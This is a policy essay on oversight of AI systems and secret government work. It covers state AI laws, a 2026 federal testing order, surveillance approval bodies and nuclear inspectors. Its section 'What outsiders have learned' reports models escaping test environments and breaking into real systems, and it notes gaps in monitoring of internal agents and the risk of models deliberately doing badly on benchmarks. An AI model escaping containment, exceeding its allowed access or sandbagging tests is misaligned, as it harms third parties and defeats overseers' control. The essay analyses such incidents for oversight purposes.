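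To address this secrecy, California and New York require companies to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due quarterly by default, although Kwon and Casper describe them simply as quarterly. California's SB 53 lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing, while New York must agree to any change. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has made no new assessment may have nothing to send.

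Kwon and Casper are right that neither law gives regulators a way to verify the summaries, since neither creates a right to inspect a company or see its test data. New York may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, but California's list of reports that officials may pass to the legislature and other agencies omits them. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

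The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is somewhat stronger. Large developers must register by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so the state will know which companies to question, although the register will not list their internal models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version gives a new state office the power to make rules. Kwon and Casper's comparison underrates this power, which the office could use to define "extensively" or ask for more than summaries.

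The EU's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the strictest rules. Providers can learn this before training ends. But a company that considers its internal model outside the Act would not send the notice.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. A law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover risks from internal use, so an auditor should have a reason to look at internal models.

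An auditor could check whether the company had followed its own review process before letting a model start training runs, which California and New York cannot do. But the company picks and pays the auditor, and a company that follows a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit.

### The June 2026 testing order

The federal government has concentrated on the period just before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those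 partners.

The process is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Brennan Center reports that President Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he feared it would stifle innovation. It also asks what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but the Fable 5 ban, ten days after the order, showed that the government had other ways to stop a release.

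Classifying the benchmark itself is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn what American testers look for. These are much weaker reasons to hide the rules of the process, but the White House has hidden those too. According to Axios' September report, *Scoop* (2026), officials showed companies the finished framework in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, so companies were relying largely on memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. Critics fear that officials are quietly deciding which companies get a head start, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

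Sources who had seen the framework told Axios in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The same report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describes one rule that affects internal deployment, which is that during the government's review, the company has to limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so staff could have used a model for months before those limits applied. A model the company never planned to release would not enter the process at all.

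*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed that the framework also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends this choice in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify them in thousands of ways, so a government test of the original may be out of date within days and give users false confidence. Oktenli adds that testing would burden small American developers more than large ones, which could help China, and that open weights let independent researchers examine a model and let hospitals or armies run one without depending on its maker.

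A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so the days before release are the last chance to prevent irreversible harm. Until then, one company controls the model as fully as it would a closed one. Oktenli is right that no single test can cover every later version, so a safe result may be little evidence that modified versions are safe. But finding that the original is dangerous would still be a good reason to delay publication.

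Part of Oktenli's argument supports more oversight of internal deployment. He would focus testing on AI agents that have passwords, can run code and are connected to live networks, because they can already act, while a model in a repository only has the potential to. Many of the agents that best fit this description are used inside the companies that built them.

### What outsiders have learned

In 2026, much of what the public learned about unreleased models came from the companies themselves. OpenAI disclosed that pre-release models with reduced safeguards had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models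 had been told they were in a simulation but discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Nolan reports that Meta also said one of its models had breached another company's systems.

These were tests rather than internal deployments, but they show that a model can harm outsiders while it is still under its developer's or a tester's control. The companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing details, which American AI law probably did not require. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that broke into a hospital's billing system and caused $900 million in losses but hurt nobody would usually not qualify. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially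 more likely. Axios reports that the state laws do not cover the Hugging Face breach and that the White House framework has no process for public incident reports. The EU does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

Companies' disclosures of model misbehavior are probably a biased sample. A company whose model breaks into someone else's systems has to expect the victim to notice. If a model misbehaved only on its developer's own servers, there might be no outside witness, so the company could keep quiet more easily.

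Outside evaluators can see some of what companies don't disclose. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, described how a Claude model acted against a real software project during one of the institute's own tests in July. Outside review therefore carries some risk too.

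Evaluators mostly get access to AI companies by invitation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither gives third parties a right of access. The US government has its own testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June order.

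Employees are the remaining source of information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and amendments removed contractors from it, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An engineer who came across a problem by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but Illinois's law protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

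### The firings at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni co-wrote Apollo Research's primer on internal deployment. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

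The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to see the rules and the messages, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, to judge between the accounts.

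The case shows a weakness in relying on employees and evaluators together. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told one more than the company allowed would probably need some other legal protection. Evaluators get much of their information from employees. If employees become afraid to speak freely, an evaluator may learn less even if it keeps its formal access.

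### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and Kwon and Casper expect foreign governments to target the most capable internal models. A detailed account of how a model found a security flaw could help criminals exploit it. Competitors can easily copy training methods that were expensive to develop. Compulsory disclosure might also lead staff to record fewer doubts in their risk assessments, because they would expect outsiders to read them.

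The cryptography findings of December 2026 are the best recent example. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the US government about them. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

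Restricting the details seems right, even though the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Replacing cryptography in banks, phones and power stations takes years, and publication could give attackers a head start. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy is useful only if someone uses the extra time to repair systems.

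The companies kept the details from the public but told the government, so they protected the secret without hiding it from every official. But it matters which officials learn it. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, which gives it a reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed. An agency with only a defensive mission would be a better judge of how quickly to warn banks and hospitals, though it might understand the mathematics less well.

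Most company secrets are less dangerous than these, and the case for keeping them from a regulator is weaker than the case for keeping them from the public. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | What the public needs | What a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing | The ability to test the model on the company's premises, without a copy |
| Unrepaired security weaknesses | A warning once repairs are ready | Enough detail to organise repairs |
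| Training methods | Nothing | Access during a specific investigation |
| Results of safety tests | A summary | The full results and methods |
| Serious incidents | A short account of the cause | The logs |
| Internal models and their permissions | A general description | An up-to-date list |

Companies can object that information shared with regulators may leak. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. Officials may also leave to work for a competitor. These risks are a reason to keep weights and training methods on the company's premises, but a list of internal models and their permissions would be far less useful to a thief.

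California and New York already exempt internal-use reports from public records requests and require officials to restrict access to them. Those protections address much of the concern about trade secrets, yet the laws still give regulators only summaries. The better argument for summaries may be that the states are not ready to handle more. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and a handful of staff could not protect or interpret the raw test results of every frontier developer.

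## Approval by an outside body before use

Regulators cannot ask about an AI model or a targeting tool that they have never heard of. A prior approval rule addresses this problem by requiring the operator to describe a planned use to an outside body and get its agreement before the use begins. Several democracies apply this rule to secret surveillance, where the people affected can't complain because they don't know about it.

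### Approval, notification and sign-off

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to hack a foreign company's email server. If it only has to notify a committee, it can go ahead even when the committee is too busy to read the notice, but if it needs the committee's approval, it has to wait. Internal sign-off also requires waiting, but the person who approves the request answers to the same boss as the person making it, as in the Department of Defense's senior review of autonomous weapons.

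An obvious weakness of requiring approval is that an agency can decide not to ask for it. After September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without going to the surveillance court. The public didn't learn of this until the New York Times reported it in December 2005. An approving body sees every request made to it, but secrecy can keep it from learning that an agency acted without asking. A clear approval rule at least gives the agency's own lawyers grounds to object, as Jack Goldsmith and other Justice Department officials did to parts of Bush's programme in 2004.

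### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The FBI generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. An FBI official swears to the facts, and a senior Justice Department official approves the application. One of the court's 11 judges then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Chief Justice selects these judges from the federal district courts. The judge reads the application and can ask for more information, but does not normally see the FBI's case file. The decision is binding, though the government can appeal. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start the surveillance first and apply within seven days.

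The government usually submits a proposed application a week before it wants a decision. Before filing a final version, it may change or withdraw the proposal in response to the court's questions. This produces two very different sets of statistics, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent both to Congress for 2025.

| Way of counting | Applications | Approved unchanged | Modified or denied in part | Denied in full |
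|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 | 8 | 0 |
| Proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 157 | 97 | 3 |

The court changed 3% of final applications and refused none, but it changed or refused 39% of proposals. The 39% figure better reflects the court's influence because it includes proposals that the government amended or dropped after learning that a judge would not accept them. It does not measure how important the changes were.

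For decades, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was known for approving nearly every application. According to The Washington Times (2018), it denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, after rejecting only 21 in roughly 40 years. Part of that increase is probably due to a change in how denials were counted, since a 2015 law first required the courts to publish their own figures (the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*).

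### The British double lock

In Britain, a minister and then a judge must approve warrants for the most intrusive powers, such as intercepting calls. The government calls this the "double lock" in a statement on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025). The judge is a Judicial Commissioner, who holds or has held high judicial office. The commissioner reads the application and reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles courts apply when reviewing government decisions.

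Critics feared that commissioners would approve anything a reasonable minister might have signed. The commissioners have since said they look more closely when a warrant affects fundamental rights. A commissioner's refusal is binding unless the minister persuades the chief commissioner to overturn it. In urgent cases the minister can act alone, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days.

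IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) counts just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers in 2023 and reports that the commissioners refused few applications. Dividing the refusals by 360,000 would be misleading, because most of the total is routine requests, such as those for phone records, that no Judicial Commissioner sees. The commissioners can also get outside technical advice from a Technology Advisory Panel, whose yearly report appears in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*.

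### The Dutch review board

The Netherlands publishes the most informative figures of the four countries. Its review board for the use of intelligence powers, the TIB, has two members with long experience as judges and a third with technical expertise. A minister first approves a request from the civilian or military intelligence service. The TIB then reads it, asks questions if anything is unclear, and applies five tests:

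- The power must be necessary.
- The harm must be in proportion to the aim.
- No milder method would do.
- The service must aim the power as narrowly as possible.
- The request must meet the law's formal requirements.

If the TIB finds the minister's approval unlawful, the service may not use the power. Approvals usually last three months, so the TIB reviews a long operation four times a year.

In its annual report for 2025, the TIB counts 4,615 requests, of which it found 206, or 4.5%, unlawful. The services got almost 70% of those approved after revising them, often to target fewer people. Sixty requests, or 1.3% of the total, were never approved.

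The TIB decided roughly 96% of cases within a week of the minister's approval, with 17 staff and a budget of €2.15 million. In urgent cases, which were 2.9% of the total, a service can start once the minister agrees orally. If the TIB later finds the approval unlawful, the service may have to destroy everything it collected.

### Germany's Independent Control Council

Germany's system is the youngest and began with a lawsuit. On 19 May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules under which the foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted foreigners' communications abroad. The court held that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners in other countries (Bundestag, 2021). According to a paper by the Bundestag's research service, the judges required a court-like body with the final say on the main steps of the surveillance, and an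 administrative body able to spot-check the whole process.

Parliament put both into the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. Former senior federal judges elected by parliament's intelligence panel make its binding decisions. The BND has to submit its surveillance orders to these judges, normally before carrying them out. GUARDINT's *Independent Control Council* lists 62 staff and a budget of €12 million, several times the TIB's. The Council reports to the panel at least every six months, but the panel's public report, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (2025), gives no refusal figures, so outsiders have little idea how often the Council rejects an order.

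When Wetzling (2024) called for reform in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, the Council still oversaw only the BND's technical surveillance and its hacking of foreigners abroad. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a large intelligence reform that transfers oversight of the services to the Council (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). The Council will also cover the domestic service, according to Rath (2026) in *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*.

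The cabinet's version of the bill went beyond surveillance. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* reports that the BND would need the Council's approval to disable state-linked hackers' servers or sabotage weapons facilities abroad. If that clause survived the Bundestag's changes, former judges will rule on these secret operations in advance.

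Critics think the reform weakens oversight overall. Kelber (2026), in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*, objects that it gives the services unprecedented powers while reducing independent supervision. He is a former federal data protection commissioner, and that office loses influence as the Council gains it, but a case from March 2026 supports his concern. The Chancellery had refused his successor access to BND files, citing the Council's primacy, and heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* reports that a court would not let the commissioner sue for it. Josef Hoch, the Council's president, rejects the criticism in an interview with Rath (2026), *Geheimdienstreform*, whose headline describes the Council's control as more effective than a court's. One strong body may well oversee the services better than four weak ones, but if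 it misses something, there may be no other body with the right to look.

### What refusal rates can show

An approval body's refusal rate depends on how many applications are bad and how many of those the body catches, so a low rate does not prove that the body is timid, though people often cite it as proof. Suppose two bodies each receive 1,000 applications and refuse 20, a rate of 2%. The first received 20 bad applications and refused them all. The second received 200 bad applications and approved 180 of them.

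A strict body can lower its own refusal rate, because applicants learn what it will reject and stop asking for it. The rate can also rise because applications get worse, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a stricter body. In the Netherlands, the share of unlawful requests rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025, and the TIB attributes part of the rise to carelessness, such as missing information. It classed over 25% of the civilian service's failures as avoidable, and about 15% of the military service's. The civilian service had cut back its internal legal checks.

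Figures on revised requests are more useful than figures on refusals alone, because they show that the board changed what the services did. But neither can reveal the bad applications that a body approved. To find those, someone has to compare approved applications with the evidence behind them.

### The Carter Page applications

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed one of the surveillance court's most controversial cases. Between October 2016 and June 2017 the court had approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications.

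The FBI relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that contradicted parts of those reports, but the FBI did not tell the court this in its later applications. The FBI also omitted from all four applications that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to describe Page as "not a source" for that agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

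The judges could not catch any of this because the contrary evidence was in files they never saw. Internal sign-off also failed, even though the FBI director and the deputy attorney general were among those who signed. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications did not establish probable cause. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to seek the surveillance, which suggests that ordinary habits could produce the same errors elsewhere.

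The inspector general therefore checked 29 other applications. FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported that the FBI could not find this file for four of the applications, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, an average of about 20 each. A fuller audit in 2021 found more than 400 breaches of the rule in the 29 applications. It also found that the file was missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications approved since 2015.

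These audits are less damning than they sound. The Justice Department told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four material. A misspelt name or a wrong date breaks the rule but doesn't make a wiretap unlawful. Page's case was probably much worse than most.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. In 2023 a British tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had held intercepted data for years without proper safeguards and had not told the people who approved its warrants.

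Prior approval was of some use in Page's case because it required the FBI to write down its claims and swear to them, which gave the inspector general a text to check against the files. After the inspector general's 2019 report, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate. It also barred officials under disciplinary review for their work on Page's applications from preparing new ones.

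### The Dutch law of 2024

In the Netherlands, a temporary law in force since 1 July 2024 changed the oversight of investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. For some powers, it ended the TIB's prior review and instead gave a separate inspection body, the CTIVD, binding authority to intervene during and after an operation. It also lets ministers appeal against the TIB's decisions under the law to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

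Supporters argued that the old rules were too slow for this kind of work. A state hacker can switch servers within hours, but a Dutch team with permission to hack the old server needed new permission to hack the next one. Under the temporary law, the team can add the new server to an existing operation and leave the check to the CTIVD. The CTIVD can also see what happens during an operation, while the TIB reviews only the plan.

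Critics replied that by the time an inspector objects, the service has already read people's messages. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 because the planned law would remove much of the advance technical review.

There is little evidence so far, as only 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5%, used the temporary law. The TIB found three of them unlawful, and the defence minister appealed against one decision. The Council of State overturned it in May 2025 because the TIB had misunderstood the facts, including how widely the minister meant the permission to apply. The case supports allowing appeals, since an approval body can wrongly reject requests as well as wrongly approve them.

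But the prospect of appeals made the TIB write longer decisions, which slowed some of the operations the law was supposed to speed up. In one long-running operation, the board expected to refuse an extension under the temporary law. It suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law as well, then approved that request so the operation could continue. This was practical, and perhaps good for Dutch security, but an overseer who advises applicants on how to succeed may find it harder to refuse them later.

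The law has also widened some surveillance. The services no longer have to justify each data stream when they explore which internet cables are worth tapping, and in 2025 they explored more streams and more kinds of stream. The TIB still sees little useful intelligence from cable tapping relative to the amount of data collected.

In December 2025 ministers sent parliament a first review of the law (Eerste Kamer's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025)). According to the parliamentary papers on 1848, members of the D66 party then asked what the responsible minister's optimism was based on, since both oversight bodies had said they could not yet give a full picture. A permanent law, planned for 2028, is likely to merge the two bodies.

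### AI systems that change after approval

A surveillance warrant usually covers one target or operation for a few months. A tool like Maven can produce a thousand targets in a day. The TIB reviews nearly 100 requests a week, and at that pace it would take more than ten weeks to review them all. An outside body could not approve each target, so it would have to approve the system.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already does something similar. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it reviews the rules agencies use to choose foreign targets abroad, but not the individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that the court approved the latest renewal in March 2025.

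However, the court has had trouble overseeing large automated systems. In 2009 the government admitted that, for more than two years, an NSA system for searching Americans' phone records had not worked the way the government had told the court it did. The NSA was automatically checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard. The agency said that no one person had fully understood the system's technical design. The court made the NSA seek approval for individual searches until the agency had fixed the problems.

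An AI tool could easily stop matching its approved description, since its supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes along with risky changes. As a compromise, the FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device describe future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. Changes within that plan need no new approval, though others may.

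For a targeting tool, the plan might allow new maps and bug fixes but require another application for a new model, type of target or region. The operator would still decide whether a change needed another application, so someone would have to inspect the system between approvals, much as the CTIVD does when a Dutch team adds a server.

Approvals that expire would also help. When a service asks to continue cable tapping, the TIB considers what the tapping has produced. A body that renewed approval for a targeting tool every three months could ask how many targets turned out to be wrong, and refuse renewal if the operator had not tried to find out.

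The judges in Page's case could not question Steele's source themselves, but a reviewer with access to an AI model can run it on test cases that the operator has never seen. These tests would expose some false claims about accuracy without relying on the operator's files. They would not show how officers use the tool under pressure, and they would require more technical staff than the TIB's single expert member and a few advisers.

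Armed forces would object to the delay. A week is short compared with the months it takes to develop a targeting system, but it could be too long for an urgent fix during a war. The American, British and Dutch bodies all allow urgent surveillance to start before they decide. That exception suits surveillance better than air strikes, because a service can delete a recording if the body later refuses approval.

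## Standing inspection by cleared reviewers

Approval bodies mostly see what the operator writes down, as the judges did in Carter Page's case. Standing inspection can fill this gap. Its inspectors belong to a permanent body, hold security clearances, and have their own right to enter sites, read files and question staff while an operation is running. They also choose what to examine, so they can find problems that nobody has complained about.

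Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every record. If a tool makes mistakes at a rate *p*, a random sample of *n* records will contain at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one target in ten is wrong, the rate that Israeli officers gave for Lavender, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of revealing a mistake. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 300 records to raise it to 95%. A small team could check that many, even for a tool that produces a thousand targets a day. But the calculation assumes that the inspectors pick the records themselves and can tell a wrong target from a right one.

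### Resident inspectors at civilian reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, began posting inspectors at the plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site usually has two inspectors, who work there every day and normally have to move on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The owner must give them the same immediate access as its own employees, and nobody may warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC can fine the owner or order a shutdown.

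An AI company or a targeting unit could host inspectors in the same way. Stix and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement for AI companies, in which a board and a team inside the company would supervise internal deployment, and cleared staff and government agencies would receive key information. The NRC sends its own inspectors to reactors even though the owners have internal safety departments.

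Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are at a plant every day. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while this happened. NRC staff had also prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 to look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to save the owner money. The agency had the access, the expertise and the power to order a shutdown, but it had started to weigh the operator's costs as if they were its own, which is usually what people mean by regulatory capture.

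The NRC has since come under pressure from the White House as well. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes reports that an official on loan from the Energy Department told NRC leaders to expect to give blanket approval to reactor projects from the Energy and Defense departments. By September 2026 the NRC was working on 27 new rules and had "rebaselined" the process that guides its reactor inspections, according to a letter to its chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

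Supporters of the overhaul have a reasonable case, because slow licensing keeps coal plants open and their pollution kills people. That is a good reason to license new reactors faster, but it hardly supports inspecting existing ones less.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Energy Department owns the sites that make and maintain American nuclear warheads, and its Secretary both operates and regulates them (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The NRC does not inspect them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government kept independent reviewers away from this work during the Cold War to maximise production, and workers and neighbours suffered serious harm. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to provide an outside check.

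GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that the Board has about 110 staff, who cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly public reports, which shows that inspectors can publish much of what they find even at a nuclear weapons plant.

The Safety Board cannot set rules, impose fines or stop work. It can send the Energy Secretary a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must accept or reject in writing, with published reasons. It can also make a legally binding demand for a report by a certain date. In January 2024 the Board recommended better transport safety at Los Alamos, which it found had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a cliff. On another project, it questioned the assumption that workers would notice a fire or spill and get out before receiving any radiation.

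The Secretary of Energy can reject recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. After the Energy Department rejected a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the Board could only require yearly progress reports on safety there.

### The dispute over Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Energy Department replaced its manual for dealing with the Safety Board with Order 140.1. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) compared the order with the law at the time and found several conflicts. The law gave the Board access to whatever it "considers necessary", but the order left those words out, so the Energy Department would decide what the Board needed. The order also let officials withhold drafts, exempted facilities where an accident would have only local effects, and defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which excluded workers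 on the site.

At about the same time, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme, shut the Board's staff out of some safety deliberations at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle warheads. Board staff had attended such meetings since at least 1993.

The Energy Department had some grounds for complaint. Its manual was 17 years old and gave the Board a power over the Department's plans that the law did not. The directors of the national laboratories said the Board had become a regulator in practice, even for work unrelated to nuclear weapons. A reviewer who never has to meet a production deadline may also ask for more caution than is sensible. But these complaints were reasons to narrow the Board's remit, which only Congress could do.

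Congress did the opposite in December 2019, amending the law to cover workers explicitly, promise the Board "prompt and unfettered access" and clarify when the Secretary may refuse. The Energy Department issued a new order six months later, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how to work together.

Changing the law took 19 months, even though the Board was unusually well placed to fight the order. It could hold public hearings on the order, and held two in 2018. Weapons plants, unlike a classified targeting tool, have thousands of workers and neighbours who vote, so members of Congress had something to gain by defending the inspectors.

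### The access dispute of 2026

On 10 March 2026, two senior energy officials, including Sosson, sent field offices a memorandum that revived much of Order 140.1. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter of protest in April.

| Question | Order 140.1 (2018) | Law since December 2019 | Memorandum (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the Board needs to see? | The Energy Department | The Board | Headquarters, if field staff think a request may exceed the Board's authority |
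| May the Board see drafts? | Officials can refuse | Yes, but it may not publish them | No |
| Does the Board's remit include workers? | No | Yes | Yes |

The officials argued that the Board is only an adviser, that some of its staff had asked for things outside its remit, and that the President and the Secretary need to deliberate in private. Officials do write more frankly when outsiders can't read their drafts, but Congress had already addressed this concern by forbidding the Board to disclose deliberative information. The memorandum also cited a clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but left out the next sentence, which gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

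In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that it had no denials of access to report (Summers 2025). A year later, it listed eight denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board 2026). At Pantex, it could not complete a review of electrical testers that help keep stray current out of nuclear explosives, because NNSA had paused its support for the review while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction.

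At least five of the eight refusals concerned the Nevada National Security Site, where the Board has no resident inspector. There, it depends more on documents and meetings, which officials can easily withhold. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the missing material includes schedules of highly hazardous activities. However, officials also refused documents about Pantex and a site in Tennessee, which do have resident inspectors, so having an inspector on site helps but doesn't guarantee access.

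The Energy Department was changing the safety rules at the same time. In August 2026 it revised 46 directives and cancelled four in an initiative called Project Velocity, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The Board had said in July that it could not see large numbers of draft directives and regulations. It can still criticise the final versions, but by then they are harder to change.

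There is no proof that these restrictions have caused an accident. Savannah River Site Watch, the campaign group that published *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), also reports a fire and radioactive release at a Savannah River laboratory on 28 October. The group says the Board had warned about fire suppression there. If so, the inspectors had found the weakness but lacked the power to make anyone fix it.

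### One member out of five

The Safety Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair's term ended, and Patricia Lee has been its only member since October of that year. GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the Board can offer little more than non-binding advice. It can't issue formal recommendations or hold hearings.

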